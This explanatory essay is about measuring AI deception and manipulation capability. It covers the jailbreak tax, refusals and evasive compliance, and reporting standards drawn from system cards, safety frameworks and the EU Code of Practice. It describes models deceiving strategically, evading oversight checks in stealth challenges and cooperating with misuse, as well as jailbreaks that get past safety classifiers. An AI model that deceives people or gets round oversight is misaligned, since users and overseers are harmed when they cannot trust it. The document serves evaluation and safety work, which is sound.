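Whether a deception score needs correcting for the jailbreak tax depends on which risk the evaluator is measuring. The invented model succeeds in 45% of its attempts under a jailbreak but would succeed in 60% if it were willing. A scammer who uses the same jailbreak gets the 45% success rate, so the lost capability does limit the harm. A model that deceives people for reasons of its own has no jailbreak in its prompt, so for that risk 60% is the relevant number and the 15-point shortfall is measurement error.

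Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets the capability levels at which the company considers extra protections, separates harmful manipulation from the risk that a model might undermine human control. It lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. The level for undermining human control is based partly on stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight.

Both numbers are approximate. A scammer can ask again after a refusal. If the model attempts the deception in 70% of runs and each request is independent, two tries will produce an attempt 91% of the time, which raises the scammer's success rate from 32% to about 41%. For a model with its own reasons to deceive, even 60% may be too low, because it could wait for a lie that was likely to work. But the people and software checking its work may be harder to fool than the players in a game.

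### Better prompts, open weights and operators

The two quantities get closer if the scammer finds a better prompt. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the strongest automated attack got 92–100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous exchanges. Under this attack, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy at maximum thinking effort. With an equally good prompt, the scammer would succeed in about 59% of attempts.

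Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers, and some complex encodings that did get through reduced the model's capability by about a third. An evaluator estimating misuse should therefore look for the prompt that gets past the safeguards with the least capability loss. The best prompt may be different for short questions than for a long deception, since the same automated attack caused a much larger loss in the agent test.

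If a developer releases a model's weights, a misuser may not need a jailbreak prompt. Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards. Costello and colleagues found little or no loss of persuasiveness in a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away. Careless training can damage a model, but a misuser can try several methods and keep the best result, or train the model on examples of successful deception. For open-weight models, willing-model skill may therefore underestimate what a misuser could achieve.

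In a third case, an operator (a business that builds a product on a model and writes its system prompt) tells the model to act as a sales agent who hides a product's defects. This is a role instruction, so if the model complies, there is no jailbreak tax, and its score under that instruction is the right one to use.

The evaluator should put the role where the operator would put it. In an automated audit for xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, but in 32% when the system prompt also encouraged it. Two earlier Grok models showed no such rise. xAI attributes the change to Grok 4.20 following system prompts more closely.

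### High scores and low scores

A model that fools its target in 80% of games can deceive at least that target with that prompt. The evaluator still has to check that luck or tactics supplied in the prompt don't explain the result, but reluctance and the jailbreak tax could only have lowered the score. A low score therefore rules out a dangerous level of skill only if the evaluator can show that these two effects lowered it by a small enough amount.

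xAI relied on a low score of this kind. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games of MakeMeSay, the codeword game, and Grok 4 had won 13%. xAI reasoned that because Grok 4.20 did poorly on such a simple test, it was unlikely to pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. That follows only if the model tried. xAI gives no refusal or attempt rate for the game, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on a version of it by refusing every time.

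xAI describes the result as "pre-mitigation", meaning before it added safeguards, which makes refusals less likely. But it doesn't specify what training the tested version had already received. Its training penalises deception, and Grok 4.20 lied less often than Grok 4 when pressured to do so in a separate test (27% against 43%). If the version that played MakeMeSay had received this training, it might have been less willing to manipulate its target, not less able.

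However, the shortfall would have to be very large to hide a high level of skill. Suppose the evaluator's limit were a 50% win rate and the model never won without trying. For an 8% score to hide 50% skill, the model would have to try in only 16% of games, or try in every game and lose 84% of its ability. An attempt rate of 90% would therefore make xAI's conclusion fairly safe for this game. It would be less informative about other kinds of manipulation, since persuasion tests agree only weakly about which models are most persuasive.

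According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges.

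In one stealth challenge, the model plays a customer support agent who can work faster by breaking rules but has to avoid getting caught in occasional checks. On another, Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models. Google doesn't say how often the model attempted the deception, so the drop could reflect less willingness to deceive, less skill at it, or both. Google also doesn't mention a jailbreak, so capability loss from jailbreaking is probably not the cause.

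### A score just under the limit

Suppose a developer will add protections if a model could succeed in at least 50% of its attempts to deceive. Under a jailbreak, it succeeds in 45%. The developer hasn't measured the tax but thinks it is between 8% and 40%, which gives a corrected score of 49% to 75%. The model is under the limit only if the tax is less than

1 − 45/50 = 10%.

Very little of the developer's range is below 10%, and sampling error weakens the case further. If the 45% comes from 700 attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 49%. If the uncorrected rate were 49%, even an 8% tax would put the corrected score at 53%. To rule out a dangerous level of skill while allowing for a 40% tax, the developer would need an observed success rate below 30%, and somewhat lower again to allow for sampling error.

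The developer can't conclude that the model is over the limit either. Google puts such models in a "cannot rule out" category and applies mitigations to them. It initially couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but further analysis showed that it hadn't. The developer could likewise add mitigations while measuring the capability loss from jailbreaking.

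If the only concern were misuse with this particular jailbreak, the 45% would need no correction and would be just under the limit. But the developer would then have to argue that nobody will find a better prompt.

### Discounting and overcorrecting

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* recommends that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. A safety case that depends on this loss of capability could fail if an attacker finds a better prompt or the developer releases a better model.

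Correcting every deception score for an assumed tax would instead overestimate the risk from some models. Suppose a developer's models have true skill levels spread evenly between 20% and 50%, the limit, and the jailbreak causes no capability loss. If the evaluator assumes a 40% tax, any score above 30% will be corrected to above 50%, so two-thirds of the models will cause false alarms. An assumed tax of 8% would cause false alarms for about 13% of them.

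A false alarm can delay a useful model or lead to unnecessary restrictions, and after several false alarms people may ignore a correct one. Missing a dangerous model could be much worse, which is a good reason to add protections when the corrected range crosses the limit. The evaluator should still report the whole range, not just the top, as the estimate of the model's skill and let whoever makes the decision choose how cautious to be.

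### The EU Code and company practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI directly addresses elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the Code to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act or show compliance in other ways. The overview gave August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission would begin enforcement.

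The Code's section on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks and mentions deception under both. Developers who sign it agree to minimise under-elicitation. Their evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers, including better prompts, and the expected conditions of use, including an operator's instructions.

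Evaluation teams should have suitable access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and the engineering support to find and fix refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". But the Code's appendix on evaluations doesn't mention evasive compliance or the jailbreak tax. An evaluator could use a jailbreak to eliminate every refusal and still report a score that was much too low. The general commitment to minimise under-elicitation would presumably cover this, but only if someone noticed the problem.

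Another provision of the Code could let a developer avoid scrutiny of a reluctant model. A developer can skip independent external evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks. For example, if the earlier model always attempts deception and succeeds 40% of the time, it scores 40%. If the new model would succeed 55% of the time when it tries, but tries in only 70% of runs, it scores 38.5% and appears safer. The Code also requires a margin for measurement error and no known differences likely to increase the risk materially, but a developer who hasn't measured the attempt rate may not know that the models differ in this way.

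Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than its own evaluators do, and says its evaluations should therefore be conservative. This matters because, under its framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk.

Google's manipulation test of Gemini 3 Pro used 610 people. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in their beliefs and in their willingness to donate or sign a petition, and separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective, and its results were not close to the alert threshold.

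Measuring frequency and effect separately is similar to separating attempt rate from skill. Google reports no refusal rate or helpful-only result for the manipulation test. That omission probably matters less for Gemini 3 Pro than for some other models, since Kowal and colleagues found that, without a jailbreak, it complied with almost every request to persuade.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows why results without safeguards are useful. Without safeguards, the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests, but with them it performed about the same. Someone who saw only the results with safeguards would have missed the improvement. Neither xAI's card for Grok 4.20 nor Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives manipulation results both with and without safeguards.

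### What to report

Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that regulators ask which persuasion tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. They also recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. A deception score from a jailbroken model also needs a measurement of the capability lost to jailbreaking. The table shows what a report on the invented model might contain.

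| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A role-play jailbreak added to the impostor's instructions, with no change to the opponents' prompts |
| Attempt rate | 70% of 1,000 games, with direct refusal in 20% and evasive compliance in 10% |
| Success rate among attempts | 45% of 700 attempts |
| Measured tax | 25% (95% confidence interval 9–38%), from 200 helpful-only games with the same jailbreak and 200 without it |
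| Corrected range | 49–74% |

A public report can describe the jailbreak by its broad type, as *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* does, because publishing the full text could help people misuse the model. The report should also state how often the deception succeeded without an attempt and whether the evaluator chose the prompt on separate runs.

With a limit of 50%, the corrected range of 49–74% can't rule out a dangerous level of skill. If more helpful-only games narrowed the range to 54–66%, the model would be over the limit. An evaluator who can't measure the tax should say so and report the tax at which the corrected score would reach the limit, which is 10% here. Readers can then judge whether that jailbreak is likely to have reduced the model's skill by more than a tenth.
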